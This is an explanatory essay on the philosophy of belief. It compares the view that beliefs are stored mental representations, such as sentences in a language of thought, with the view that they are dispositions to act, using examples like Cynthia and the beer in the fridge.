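# Belief as a disposition, and the charge that theories of mind turn beliefs into inner objects

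## What does it mean to believe something, and what are the rival accounts?

Philosophers of mind use the word "belief" for the attitude a person has when she takes something to be true. The word covers everyday beliefs as well as religious and political convictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) includes among its examples that we have heads and that a coffee mug is on the desk. People can believe such things without reflecting on them, and believing them involves no particular doubt, although in everyday English people often keep "I believe that" for articles of faith or matters they are unsure about.

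Suppose Cynthia is lying on the couch and believes there is beer in the fridge. This example comes from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's 2025 paper *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief*. If she gets up and walks to the kitchen, we would naturally explain this by saying that she wanted a beer and believed there was one in the fridge. Philosophers call this everyday practice of explaining people by what they believe and want "folk psychology". Few of them dispute that it is useful, but they disagree about what in Cynthia, if anything, makes the explanation true.

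### Attitudes and their contents

Belief is one of the states that philosophers call propositional attitudes. A report of such a state consists of a subject, an attitude and a that-clause. If Cynthia believes that there is beer in the fridge, her roommate fears that there is, and a guest hopes that there is, they have different attitudes to the same proposition. A proposition is what a sentence expresses, and sentences in different languages can express the same one. Galileo might have said "La terra si muove" where an English speaker says "the earth moves", and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, they share a belief.

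The proposition gives the content of the belief, which is what the belief says about the world. Content settles how things would have to be for the belief to be true. If the roommate gave in and finished the last bottle an hour ago, Cynthia's belief is now false, although nothing in Cynthia has changed. Her desire for a beer works the other way round. An empty fridge leaves the desire unsatisfied, but it doesn't show that the desire was a mistake. Philosophers describe this as a difference in "direction of fit": a belief is supposed to match the world, while a desire is satisfied when the world comes to match it. (What propositions themselves are is a separate and old dispute. Some philosophers take them to be sets of possible worlds, others something with a structure like that of a sentence. One can compare accounts of belief without settling it.)

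Content is different from the thing that carries it. A note on the kitchen counter that reads "beer in fridge" is made of ink and paper, and its content is that there is beer in the fridge. A drawing of the fridge with a bottle on the shelf could carry much the same content. A representation, as the term is used here, is a state inside a system that carries content and that the system uses because it carries that content.

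Representations in this sense need not resemble words, and they can be very simple. Certain marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere magnetic north tends downward, so bacteria that swim in that direction reach deeper water, away from the surface oxygen that is toxic to them. The philosopher Fred Dretske held that a system represents when it has the function of tracking some feature of the world, and by that standard the magnets represent the direction of oxygen-poor water. He still denied that the bacteria have full-fledged beliefs, because he thought belief required an integrated set of such systems, acquired partly by learning. So even Dretske, who built beliefs out of representations, thought a representation must also play the right role to count as a belief.

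### Standing beliefs and occurrent thoughts

Cynthia still believes that there is beer in the fridge while she is asleep. This is a standing belief, one that a person has even when she isn't thinking about it. When it strikes her halfway through a film that there is beer in the fridge, she has an occurrent thought, a brief episode at a particular time.

The same contrast exists outside the mind. "Corina runs a six-minute mile" can be true while she is in bed, unlike "Corina is running a six-minute mile." But the first sentence is true only if there are conditions in which the second would be true.

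Many philosophers call standing beliefs "dispositional beliefs", but using that label doesn't commit them to the view that beliefs are dispositions. Someone who thinks beliefs are stored items can also explain the contrast between standing and occurrent beliefs. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, describe the standing belief as a content in storage and the occurrent one as the same content in an activated state, for example in working memory. If anything, occurrent beliefs are more awkward for the dispositionalist, because a passing thought looks like something a disposition produces rather than a disposition itself.

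### What a disposition is

A fragile glass tends to break when struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) calls striking the stimulus condition and breaking the manifestation. The manifestation may never occur. A glass that sits in a cupboard for fifty years and is then melted down without ever breaking was fragile the whole time.

This suggests a simple definition, which Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all endorsed: an object is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C came about. The definition has counterexamples in both directions. A carefully packed glass would not break if struck, yet it seems to be as fragile as ever. David Lewis imagined a person who hates styrofoam and tears a styrofoam dish apart whenever he hears the sound it makes when struck. If he is within earshot, the dish would break if struck, but it still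 isn't fragile.

The usual repair is to add "other things being equal" (*ceteris paribus*). A fragile glass would then be one that would break if struck, in the absence of packing material and other interference. Critics reply that nobody can list all the possible interferences, and that without a list the definition may amount to the claim that the glass would break unless it didn't. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman proposed instead that an object is disposed to do M in C if it would do M in a suitable proportion of the possible situations in which C holds. This allows one glass to be more fragile than another, but it requires a way to measure proportions among infinitely many situations, which is hard to supply. Some philosophers defend the simple definition and deny that the packed glass is disposed to break when struck. These difficulties give little reason to doubt that glasses are fragile,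 and the qualifying clause is not peculiar to psychology, since many respectable claims in physics also hold only when other things are equal.

Each of Cynthia's dispositions needs the clause. She is disposed to go to the fridge when she wants a beer, but not if she has sprained her ankle, and perhaps not if a guest is watching and she would rather not share. Her dispositions are also more varied than those of a glass. Fragility arguably has several triggers (striking, twisting, shaking), but Cynthia is disposed to do different kinds of things on different occasions. As Schwitzgebel explains in *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022), someone who believes that there is beer in the fridge is disposed to act in certain ways and also to have certain experiences, such as surprise at finding none. She is also disposed to draw conclusions, for instance that there is beer in the house.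 Her dispositional profile is the whole pattern of these tendencies.

The bonds between the glass's molecules explain why it breaks. This underlying structure is the categorical basis of the glass's disposition to break. A china cup is also fragile but has a different structure, so knowing that something is fragile tells us little about what it is made of. Philosophers disagree about how closely a disposition is connected to its basis. David Armstrong identified the two. Elizabeth Prior, Robert Pargetter and Frank Jackson argued that a disposition is the further property of having some basis or other. On their view, the glass and the cup can share the property of fragility even though their structures differ.

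### Two questions about Cynthia

"What is going on in Cynthia when she believes that there is beer in the fridge?" can be a constitutive question about what makes it true that she believes this, or an architectural question about what mechanisms in her brain support her believing it. People confuse these two questions about belief all the time, though they rarely confuse the corresponding questions about the glass. A materials scientist who describes the bonds has explained why this glass is fragile, but not what it is for a thing to be fragile.

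Schwitzgebel's *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022) uses a comparison with extraversion to separate the architectural question about belief from the constitutive one. If every extravert turned out to have a switch in the brain set to "E", the switch would help to explain why extraverts behave as they do. But being an extravert would still be a matter of how one acts and feels around other people, and we would be wrong to define it as having the switch. Schwitzgebel allows that, in the same way, a representation with the content "there is beer in the fridge" might be present whenever somebody believes that there is beer in the fridge, but he doesn't define belief by it. A person can therefore accept stored representations as an answer to the architectural question and deny that they answer the constitutive one.

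The encyclopedia entry on belief contains a thought experiment that isolates the question of what believing consists in. An alien called Rudolfo settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. He behaves, and is disposed to behave, just as a human would, but nobody knows what is inside his head. Does he believe that a field goal is worth three points? Someone who readily says yes treats the pattern of actual and possible behaviour as what matters, while someone who first wants to know how Rudolfo stores information thinks inner structure is part of believing. Both can agree that in humans the pattern depends on representations in the brain.

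Some philosophers deliberately answer the two questions together. In *Against dispositionalism*, Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum propose that beliefs are relations to structured mental representations, and that psychological generalizations about how people acquire, store and change beliefs determine which relations these are. On that approach, a discovery about how people store beliefs can be a discovery about what belief is, roughly as chemists learned what water is from a discovery about molecules.

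### The main positions

Representationalists hold that to believe something is to have a mental representation with that content that plays the right causal role. On this view, Cynthia's belief that there is beer in the fridge is an inner state with that content, which she can use in reasoning and draws on when she wants a drink. Jerry Fodor, the best-known representationalist, took such states to be sentences in an inner language of thought, while others have compared them to maps.

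Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act and react in the ways characteristic of people who believe it. On this view, Cynthia believes that there is beer in the fridge because she would go there for one, would say yes if asked, would be surprised to find none, and so on. It doesn't matter what in her brain produces these dispositions. Philosophers usually trace the view to Ryle, and Schwitzgebel is its most active current defender.

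Interpretationists hold that a system has the beliefs included in the best interpretation of its behaviour. Daniel Dennett thought that Cynthia has the belief if crediting her with it, along with suitable desires, reveals a pattern in her behaviour that others can use to predict what she will do. He and Donald Davidson, the other leading interpretationist, accepted that two conflicting interpretations might sometimes be equally good, with no further fact about which is correct.

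Eliminativism is the view that there are no beliefs. Paul Churchland argued that folk psychology is a theory, that a mature neuroscience will show it to be badly wrong, and that scientists will then abandon the term "belief" as they abandoned "phlogiston", the substance that early chemists thought burning things gave off. On this view, Cynthia still walks to the fridge, but not because she believes anything.

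Dispositionalism and interpretationism are close relatives, and Mandelbaum and Ballarini group them together as "superficialism". The main difference is that interpretationists stick to behaviour an outsider could observe, whereas recent dispositionalists count private feelings and silent inferences too. Functionalism, another name that comes up constantly, cuts across the list. A functionalist thinks that what makes a state a belief is its typical causes and effects, much as a hard drive is a hard drive because of what it does for a computer, whether it uses magnetic tape or lasers. Fodor and Dennett can both accept that. One can even see the dispositionalist as a functionalist who defines belief by its effects alone and leaves out causes such as having seen the bottles. (The fit isn't perfect, since Ryle did not think that dispositions cause their manifestations.)

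Representationalism is probably the majority view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most contemporary philosophers of mind accept the bulk of it, and Schwitzgebel, who rejects it, also calls it probably dominant. In the abstract of *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* (2023), he objects that it ends up "reifying a cartoon sketch of the mind". To reify something is to treat it as a thing when it is not one, but is instead, for example, a pattern, a property or a way of describing. Ordinary grammar makes it easy to reify beliefs. We say that Cynthia "has" a belief, as she has a bottle opener, and "her belief" can refer to the proposition she accepts, to an item stored in her memory, or to the fact that she takes there to be beer in the fridge.

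## Why have philosophers thought that beliefs are sentences stored in the brain?

According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, forerunners of the idea that people think in an inner language include Plato, Aristotle and, most elaborately, the medieval philosopher William of Ockham. Jerry Fodor turned the idea into a hypothesis of cognitive science in his 1975 book *The Language of Thought*. He proposed that the brain contains a system of symbols that combine by rules, as words do in sentences, and that thinking consists of operations on these symbols. The inner language needn't be English or any other language people speak, so infants and animals could have one too.

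Hartry Field reached a similar view in 1978 from a puzzle about propositions. Cynthia's belief seems to relate her to the proposition that there is beer in the fridge. But a proposition is abstract, with no location or effects, so it is hard to see how a brain could be related to one. Field split the relation in two. Cynthia stands in some physical relation to a sentence in her brain, and that sentence means that there is beer in the fridge. Psychologists can then study what the brain does with the sentence and leave others to explain how it gets its meaning, a question that still has no agreed answer.

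Stephen Stich, a critic of the view, sets out the case for it with some care in *Beliefs as Mental Sentences* (1983). He presents the view as a hypothesis about what beliefs turn out to be, rather than an account of what the word "belief" means.

### The belief box

Stich imagines that we find a tiny television screen inside his head, covered with English sentences. If they were the text of Gibbon's *Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire*, nobody would take them for his beliefs. Suppose instead that the screen shows one sentence for each thing he believes, and that a sentence about an elephant appears when an elephant walks into view and vanishes when it leaves. Even then, if surgeons could remove the screen without changing anything he thought or did, the sentences would be only a by-product of his beliefs. There would be good reason to call them his beliefs only if they had the effects that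 beliefs have. For instance, a device might scan the screen, find "All Italians love pasta" and "Sven is an Italian", and add "Sven loves pasta". Covering one of the first two sentences should then prevent the third from appearing.

A brain could contain sentences even though nothing in it looks like one, just as a cassette tape can hold a whole novel without anything on it looking like a sentence. There would have to be a code that maps words onto types of neural state, and relations between words, such as one coming right after another, onto relations between those states. Stich doubted that anyone could say in general when a brain state counts as encoding a sentence.

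Philosophers often say that a sentence that functions as a belief is in the "belief box", a phrase that comes from Stephen Schiffer. A sentence meaning that there is beer in the fridge is in Cynthia's belief box if evidence tends to put it there, if she can use it as a premise, and if it guides what she does to get what she wants. The same sentence in her "desire box" would lead her to try to make it true. If she were only imagining that there was beer in the fridge, the sentence would play neither role. Mandelbaum and Ballarini point out that the metaphor is only meant to mark such differences in function. The sentences could be scattered all over the brain, and there could be several copies of one.

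So the representationalist needs dispositions too, since being in the box is a matter of how the brain tends to use a sentence.

### From a belief and a desire to an action

Stich gives a simple example of how this is supposed to work. Sven wants to visit New Zealand and believes that he needs a visa, so he comes to want a visa. The general pattern is that a desire to do A and a belief that doing A requires doing B produce a desire to do B. One might explain Cynthia's case as follows, with capitals for inner symbols.

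1. Her belief box contains THERE IS BEER IN THE FRIDGE. It also contains IF THERE IS BEER IN THE FRIDGE, THEN GOING TO THE FRIDGE BRINGS IT ABOUT THAT I HAVE A BEER.
2. A process in her brain detects pairs of the form P and IF P THEN Q, whatever P and Q may be, and adds Q to the belief box. Here it adds GOING TO THE FRIDGE BRINGS IT ABOUT THAT I HAVE A BEER.
3. Her desire box contains I HAVE A BEER. Another process detects a desire of the form R together with a belief of the form DOING A BRINGS IT ABOUT THAT R, and adds a desire to do A.
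4. Cynthia can go to the fridge without further planning, so the new desire sets off the movements, and she gets up.

These operations are formal, which means they depend on the shape and arrangement of the symbols, not on what the symbols mean. Similarly, a lock turns for any key of the right shape. But the result also makes sense given what the symbols mean, because if the two beliefs in step 1 are true, so is the belief that step 2 adds.

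This is much too simple as a model of Cynthia. She may also want to stay on the couch, so something has to weigh her desires against each other. If the visa costs a month's wages, Sven may give up on New Zealand instead of coming to want the visa. Stich notes that the mental sentence theorist only has to claim that some central patterns of mental causation depend on form, not that all mental causation does.

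The rules also can't all be sentences in the box. If the rule in step 2 were one more stored sentence, Cynthia would need another rule for applying it, then another for applying that one, and so on. Lewis Carroll made this point about logic in 1895. *The Best Game in Town* (Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum 2022), a long survey of the evidence for a language of thought, therefore treats such rules as built into the machinery without being represented anywhere. So Cynthia can reason in accordance with a rule she hasn't stored, because her brain is disposed to reason that way.

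### Three arguments

The argument from productivity starts from the fact that people can think indefinitely many thoughts. You have probably never considered whether a heron has ever stood on the roof of a tax office, but you can easily consider it now. A finite brain can't store a separate symbol for every such thought, but it can store a finite stock of parts and rules for combining them.

The argument doesn't need infinitely many thoughts, which nobody lives long enough to think. A thousand names and a hundred verbs like "loves" give a hundred million thoughts of the form "Ann loves Bob", and nobody learns these one at a time. So thoughts very probably have reusable parts. It doesn't follow that the parts are arranged as in a sentence, because a mapmaker with a few symbols can also draw indefinitely many maps. The argument also concerns the thoughts that Cynthia *could* have, and gives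 little evidence about how she keeps the ones she believes.

Systematicity is the fact that the ability to think some thoughts comes with the ability to think certain others. Anyone who can think that Ann loves Bob can also think that Bob loves Ann. Fodor contrasted this with learning a language from a phrase book. A tourist may memorise how to ask for the station without being able to ask for anything else, but a speaker of the language who can say that Ann loves Bob can also say that Bob loves Ann. If thoughts are built from symbols, systematicity is easy to explain, because both thoughts use the same three symbols in a different order.

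Some philosophers reply that the fact needs no such explanation. Gareth Evans argued that nobody has the thought that Ann loves Bob unless she could also think that Bob loves Ann, so systematicity might be part of what we mean by having a thought. I don't think this gets rid of the question, because some creatures meet Evans's standard and something in them must explain how. Maps are a bigger problem, because anyone who can make a map that shows Ann's house north of Bob's can also make one that shows the reverse. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues accept that maps may be built from parts in this way, and they make little use of productivity or systematicity. They also allow that some languages of thought may not be fully systematic.

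The argument from rational causation bears most directly on belief. Suppose Maggie believes that all Italians love pasta, and then learns that everyone at Sven's party is Italian. She will probably come to believe that everyone at the party loves pasta. Some states of her brain have caused another, and the new belief follows logically from the earlier ones. Neurons respond to electrical and chemical signals, not to facts about Italians, so we need to explain why causes in the brain should respect logic. Computers suggested an explanation. Logicians had found that one can check many inferences by their form alone, and Alan Turing showed how a machine could carry out formal procedures of this kind. If Maggie's beliefs are sentences, her brain can respect logic in the same way, by reacting to the sentences' shapes.

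The same hypothesis explains why people fail to draw some conclusions. In another of Stich's examples, David believes that Bart is a spy. Bart is the president of Yale, but David may not believe that the president of Yale is a spy. If beliefs are sentences, David has two symbols for one man, and his brain won't connect them until he acquires another sentence, meaning that Bart is the president of Yale.

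But people are often bad at logic. Gary Lupyan (2023), in *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?*, objected that we should find it much easier to follow rules if logical symbols underlie so much of our thinking. Experiments on belief bias give evidence for both sides. People often judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion, which looks like a failure to notice logical form. But they are also slower to reject "penguins fly" when it is the conclusion of a valid argument than of an invalid one, even if they are asked only whether the conclusion is believable. So they seem to register logical form automatically, even though they often judge arguments wrongly.

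A more serious limit is that the argument from rational causation covers only part of our reasoning, and perhaps not the larger part. Suppose Cynthia finds the fridge door ajar and an empty bottle on the counter, and concludes that her roommate has given in. Her conclusion doesn't follow from what she sees by any rule of logic. She has to judge which explanation is best given everything else she knows, and any of her beliefs might matter. Fodor himself argued in 2000 that formal operations on symbols, as then understood, could not account for this kind of inference.

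### The challenge to neural networks

In 1988 Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn used systematicity to challenge connectionists, who model the mind with neural networks. These networks consist of many simple units joined by connections of varying strength. In the simplest networks, a single unit can stand for the whole proposition that Ann loves Bob. No part of that unit stands for Ann, so someone could build a network that has this unit but can't represent that Bob loves Ann. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that a network that operates on structured symbols is just one way of building a language of thought, and that the designers of any other network haven't explained why thought is systematic.

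Paul Smolensky replied with a way of building structure out of vectors, which are lists of numbers that can describe the activity of many units at once. One takes a vector for each person and a vector for each role, multiplies each person by his or her role, and adds the results:

$$\text{ann} \otimes \text{lover} + \text{bob} \otimes \text{loved}$$

The symbol ⊗ stands for the tensor product, which multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other. Swapping Ann and Bob gives a different sum, and with suitable role vectors a network can recover who loves whom from either sum. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues object that this only simulates composition, because the original vectors don't remain as parts of the sum. But if the network can recover them when needed, it isn't obvious that systematic thought requires more.

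Other critics pointed out that symbols don't guarantee systematicity either. A programmer can easily write rules that allow ANN LOVES BOB but not BOB LOVES ANN. So the classical theorist also has to assume that the rules of the inner language are general enough.

Later experiments partly support both sides. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained networks to turn commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. Networks trained on "jump" only by itself nearly always failed at "jump twice", although their training had included "twice" with other verbs. In 2023 the same researchers trained another network on a long series of small tasks in which the meanings of the words kept changing. It then combined new words about as well as human participants did, though it still failed at some kinds of combination that weren't in its training. Fodor and Pylyshyn were right that neural networks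 don't become systematic automatically, but a network can acquire a good deal of systematicity from training, without a designer building in symbols. The behaviour alone doesn't settle whether such a network has in effect developed symbols of its own.

### The modern evidence

Fodor used to say that the language of thought was the only game in town. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues don't think that it is or ever was. They accept that people also think with images, maps and associations, so they need a way to tell a language of thought from these other formats. They use six properties:

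- Discrete constituents. One can delete "square" from "that is a pink square object" and leave the other words alone. In a picture of a pink square, the same patch shows both the colour and the shape.
- Role-filler independence. The symbol for John is the same whether he loves or is loved, and the role of lover is the same whoever fills it.
- Predicate-argument structure. Applying a predicate to something gives a whole that is true or false, as in "John smokes".
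- Logical operators, i.e. symbols for "not", "and", "or" and "if".
- Inferential promiscuity. The system can use the representation in inferences automatically and without the help of a natural language.
- Abstract content. A symbol can stand for bottles in general, with no particular shape or colour.

A format doesn't need all six properties to count as language-like, and some formats can be more language-like than others. The language of thought hypothesis predicts that the properties tend to occur together. That would be surprising if there were no language of thought, because the evidence for one property often looks nothing like the evidence for another.

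Benedek Kurdi and Yarrow Dunham (2021) tested whether implicit attitudes are mere associations, as psychologists had usually assumed. Implicit attitudes are quick evaluations that psychologists measure indirectly, for example by how fast people sort names together with pleasant or unpleasant words. Participants read that if they saw a green circle, they could conclude that someone called Ibbonif was trustworthy, and that if they saw a purple pentagon, they could conclude that he was malicious. Then one of the shapes appeared. Association alone should have left participants neutral about Ibbonif, since they had all read one good word and one bad word about him. But their implicit attitudes depended on which shape they saw, and those who saw the pentagon formed a negative one. When participants read only that a pentagon would mean he was malicious, and no shape followed, they formed no attitude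 either way, although the name and the bad word had appeared together.

This is good evidence that something in the participants was sensitive to the word "if", but weaker evidence about what they stored afterwards. A sceptic could say they worked out that Ibbonif was malicious and then stored only an association between him and something bad.

Other experiments test whether children and animals think with logical operators. In a study by Shilpa Mody and Susan Carey (2016), an experimenter hides one sticker in either cup A or cup B and another in either cup C or cup D, and then shows that A is empty. A child who represents A OR B and NOT A can infer that there is a sticker in B. A child who only thinks that each cup may have a sticker will rule out A but have no reason to prefer B to C or D. The experimenters used four cups because with only two, both children would pick B. Children of two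 and a half succeed with two cups but fail with four, while three-year-olds and five-year-olds succeed with four, the older ones more often. Griffin, an African grey parrot, chose correctly on nearly every trial of a similar task in which guessing would have been right a third of the time.

Carey doubts that the young children and baboons in such tasks use a symbol for "or". She thinks they simulate one possibility at a time, which would explain why, in some versions, three-year-olds choose the certain option only about half the time. But in a version by Stephanie Alderete and Fei Xu that used transparent gumball machines and put less strain on memory, three-year-olds chose correctly about 90% of the time, picking the machine that was certain to deliver the right gumball. In their reply to Carey and the other commentators, *The Language of Thought Hypothesis as a Working Hypothesis in Cognitive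 Science*, Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023) took this as tentative support for the view that the task's demands caused the earlier failures, but they agreed that the debate is still open.

### Are the six properties too easy to find?

The journal published 30 commentaries with the survey, and several objected that the six properties are so loose that one can find them almost anywhere. Nuhu Osman Attah and Edouard Machery complained that even a mistake such as attributing the colour of one object to another counts as evidence of role-filler independence. Roskies and Allen (2023), in *Language-of-thought hypothesis*, argued that the hypothesis is at most a useful simplification. On their view, the brain's mechanisms don't fully meet the requirements for a language of thought, but describing them as if they did is sometimes helpful.

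Quilty-Dunn and colleagues replied that not every mistake of this kind is evidence about the format of a representation. Suppose somebody glances at a blue square and a red circle and sees a blue circle and a red square. Her visual system may have detected the colours and shapes separately and then combined them wrongly, which wouldn't show what format the result is in. Their evidence concerns objects that people have seen correctly and are holding in memory. People can forget whether a book was open and still remember its colour, and they sometimes transfer such features in memory from one object to another. Psychologists once thought that the features of a remembered object were stored as a unit, which, if true, would have counted against a language of thought for objects.

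I think this refutes the charge that the hypothesis is empty. It is a weaker reply to Roskies and Allen, since a mechanism could pass these tests and still only approximate a language. In another commentary, Sam Whitman McGrath and colleagues asked whether the six properties make something a language of thought or are only signs of a deeper mechanism. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues admitted that they don't know, though their working hypothesis is that the properties are signs. If so, a system could have all six properties and still lack a language of thought.

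### From structured symbols to beliefs

Even if the case is sound, it shows only that many of the formats in which minds represent things are languages of thought, a conclusion Quilty-Dunn and colleagues call somewhat modest. They deliberately looked at areas such as vision and infant reasoning, where one would least expect to find a language. All three also think that beliefs are mental representations, but have mostly argued for that elsewhere.

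Their conclusion doesn't by itself imply that each belief is a stored sentence. A sentence-like representation that keeps track of a rabbit for a few seconds is very different from a belief that somebody keeps for forty years. Maggie's brain might store memories in some other format, put sentences together from them when she has something to work out, and discard the sentences afterwards. And some beliefs don't seem to have a sentence of their own. Cynthia believes that her fridge is smaller than Ouagadougou, but she probably didn't have a sentence to that effect in her head before anyone asked. Representationalists usually say that she can quickly derive it from sentences that she does have.

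## How can believing something be a disposition?

Cynthia may have nothing stored in her mind about whether her fridge is smaller than Ouagadougou. But she would say at once that it is if anyone asked, and she would suspect a joke if a guest claimed that the fridge was bigger. Dispositionalists think that her believing the fridge is smaller consists in her having tendencies like these. They disagree about which tendencies matter, and about whether a definition of belief may mention a person's desires and other beliefs.

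### Readiness to act

The idea that belief is a disposition is older than the debate about stored sentences. Engel (2005) finds it in the Scottish philosopher Alexander Bain and in Charles Peirce, the founder of American pragmatism. Peirce called belief a habit of mind that lasts for some time and is mostly unconscious. He identified it with possible rather than actual behaviour.

Frank Ramsey made the idea quantitative in 1926. He complained, in a passage that *Ramsey's Psychological Theory of Belief* quotes, that it isn't very enlightening to tell people how strongly to believe something unless we know what believing it to that degree amounts to. His own answer was that the degree of a belief is, roughly, the extent to which we are prepared to act on it. Suppose a traveller at a crossroads takes the road he thinks is right, and then sees a farmer some way off across the fields. The more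 confident he is, the less far he will walk to ask the way. If *r* is the value to him of reaching the right place, *w* the value of reaching the wrong one, and *f(d)* the cost of the longest walk he would just be willing to make, then his confidence *p* that he is on the right road is

$$p = 1 - \frac{f(d)}{r - w}$$

The formula comes from setting the value of asking, *r − f(d)*, equal to the value of carrying on without asking, *pr + (1 − p)w*. If the right place is worth 100 to him, the wrong place is worth 0, and the walk reduces the value of asking by 20, his confidence, *p*, is 0.8.

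In a paper of 1932–33, Richard Braithwaite defined belief as follows. Someone believes that P if and only if she entertains P and is disposed to act as if P were true. Entertaining a proposition is only having it in mind, so the disposition distinguishes believing it from merely considering it. The first condition suits beliefs a person is thinking about better than beliefs she has while asleep. Ruth Barcan Marcus's 1990 definition, quoted in *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025), omits that condition. On her definition, someone believes that P just in case she is disposed to act as if P obtained, under certain circumstances that include her desires and needs as well as her surroundings.

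People can act as if there were beer in the fridge in different ways, depending on what they want. Someone who wants a beer goes to the kitchen, while a recovering alcoholic may stay out of it. This is why Marcus mentions desires. Ramsey's formula also depends on desires, because using it requires knowing how much the traveller cares about where he ends up.

### Ryle's open-ended list

Gilbert Ryle discussed this variety in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). A baker bakes, but a grocer doesn't "groce". He sells sugar, weighs tea and wraps butter, and being a grocer doesn't consist in any one of these activities. Ryle thought that many mental words work similarly. Someone who believes that the ice is thin tells others so, objects when they deny it and draws conclusions from it. Ryle wrote that she is also "prone to skate warily, to shudder, to dwell in imagination on possible disasters".

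The list of things a believer would say, do and imagine has no end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle*, this is one reason it is wrong to read Ryle as translating "Jones believes that the earth is round" into statements about what Jones would do. Ryle compared such a sentence to a season ticket. It entitles whoever has it to infer what Jones will say, do and imagine, and to explain these things afterwards. Nobody can fully write down the limits on these inferences. If we say that John knows French, we expect him to understand *Le Monde*, but we don't take the claim back because he fails to follow a question when drunk or mistranslates a highly technical treatise.

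This describes well how we use sentences about belief, but it explains less well what makes them true. A ticket may be good or bad, and we would like to know what makes this one good. Ryle answered that it is true that Jones has the belief if he does, or would do, enough of the things on the list. It is a separate question whether anyone can say what belongs on the list without already talking about beliefs and desires, and most philosophers came to think that nobody could.

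### The umbrella and the charge of circularity

Cynthia might take an umbrella when she leaves the house because she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. She would also take it if she wanted to get wet and believed that carrying an umbrella attracts rain. But if she wanted to get wet and believed it would rain, and didn't think umbrellas attract rain, she would leave it at home. So neither taking an umbrella nor any other behaviour is characteristic of people who believe it will rain.

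Knowing more of Cynthia's dispositions would not settle the question. If she wants to get wet and thinks umbrellas attract rain, she should take one on sunny days too, and keep it closed when the rain starts. If she instead leaves it at home under a clear sky and opens it at the first drops, the strange explanation seems refuted. But we can save it by supposing she thinks that umbrellas attract rain only when there are already clouds, and that an open umbrella funnels water onto the person holding it. Each repair makes the explanation more absurd, but it still fits what she does.

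If we define her belief by behaviour alone, we might say that she believes it will rain if she is disposed to take an umbrella, provided that she wants to stay dry and believes that umbrellas keep rain off. But this definition mentions a desire and another belief. If we then define the desire to stay dry as a disposition to take an umbrella when one believes it will rain, our definitions are circular. Roderick Chisholm pressed this objection in 1957. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel 2002) discusses an example in which Geronimo believes that his aunt will arrive at the station in twenty-five minutes. He is disposed to go there only if he wants to meet her and isn't too confused about the way.

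The behaviourist project is to explain all talk about minds in terms that don't mention minds. The objection shows that this can't be done one belief at a time, but it doesn't show that belief is not a disposition. A dispositionalist can either define all mental states together or give up the behaviourist project.

### Defining belief and desire together

Robert Stalnaker took the first course in *Inquiry* (1984). He gave two definitions, each of which mentions the other state:

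- Someone desires that P if and only if she is disposed to act in ways that would tend to make P true in a world where all her beliefs were true.
- Someone believes that P if and only if she is disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy her desires in a world where P and her other beliefs were true.

A possible world is a complete way things might have been. Taking the umbrella would tend to keep Cynthia dry in worlds where it rains and umbrellas work as usual, so under the definitions we can credit her with the ordinary belief and desire.

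Definitions that refer to each other can still fix what they define, just as the equations *x + y* = 10 and *x − y* = 4 together fix both unknowns. But Stalnaker's definitions of belief and desire both state the same condition, that what Cynthia is disposed to do would tend to get her what she wants if things were as she believes. That is like having only *x + y* = 10, which many pairs of numbers satisfy. The belief that umbrellas attract rain, paired with the desire to get wet, also meets Stalnaker's condition.

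Stalnaker saw this and added a condition about causes. Someone who believes that P must be in a state that, in good conditions, she would be in only if P were true, and because it was true. For example, people with working eyes and a view of the sky tend to expect rain when it is coming. Umbrellas don't attract rain, so good conditions would not lead people to think that they do. The condition rules out the strange explanation, but Stalnaker now has to say which conditions are good, and he can't simply say that they are those in which people believe only what is true. Belief also now depends on what caused Cynthia's state as well as on what she is disposed to do.

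Definitions of desire like Stalnaker's also face the complaint, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that they are too permissive. In an example from Graham Oddie, which *On Desire 2018. Part 02* (2018) recounts, a demon plants a chip in a man's brain that makes him turn on any radio within reach whenever he believes he can. By Stalnaker's definition, this man desires that the radios be on, although he may see nothing good about it and get nothing from it. Stalnaker could reply that the man does have a desire, though an odd one. If the man has no such desire, the mistake also affects Stalnaker's definition of belief, which depends partly on what would satisfy a person's desires.

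Ramsey's work suggested two further ways of working out both a person's beliefs and her desires from her choices. One uses bets. Suppose Cynthia prefers wine to water but doesn't care which of two bets she gets, one that pays wine if a coin lands heads and water if it lands tails, and another that pays the reverse. If she doesn't care about the coin for its own sake, she must be equally confident of heads and tails. We can then use the coin to measure her desires. If she is indifferent between a certain beer and the first bet, she values beer halfway between water and wine. Once we have such values, we can offer her bets on rain and work out how confident she is that it will rain. But the method assumes that she chooses what has the highest expected value for her, and that we know what she takes our offers to mean. If she thought "rain" meant sunshine, we would accurately measure her confidence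 in sunshine but describe it as confidence in rain.

The other way is a logical technique that Ramsey devised for scientific theories and David Lewis applied to the mind in 1972. Lewis compared it to a detective's story. The detective announces that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body, that X had once been Body's partner, and that Y set a bomb in the attic. He describes each culprit partly by reference to the others, but this is not circular, because the culprits are whichever three people fit the story as a whole.

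One can do the same for beliefs and desires:

1. Write down everything that people ordinarily assume about how mental states are connected with perception, with action and with each other. A tiny part of it might read: seeing dark clouds tends to cause the belief that it will rain; being soaked and cold tends to cause the desire to stay dry; and the two together, but neither alone, tend to cause a person to take an umbrella.
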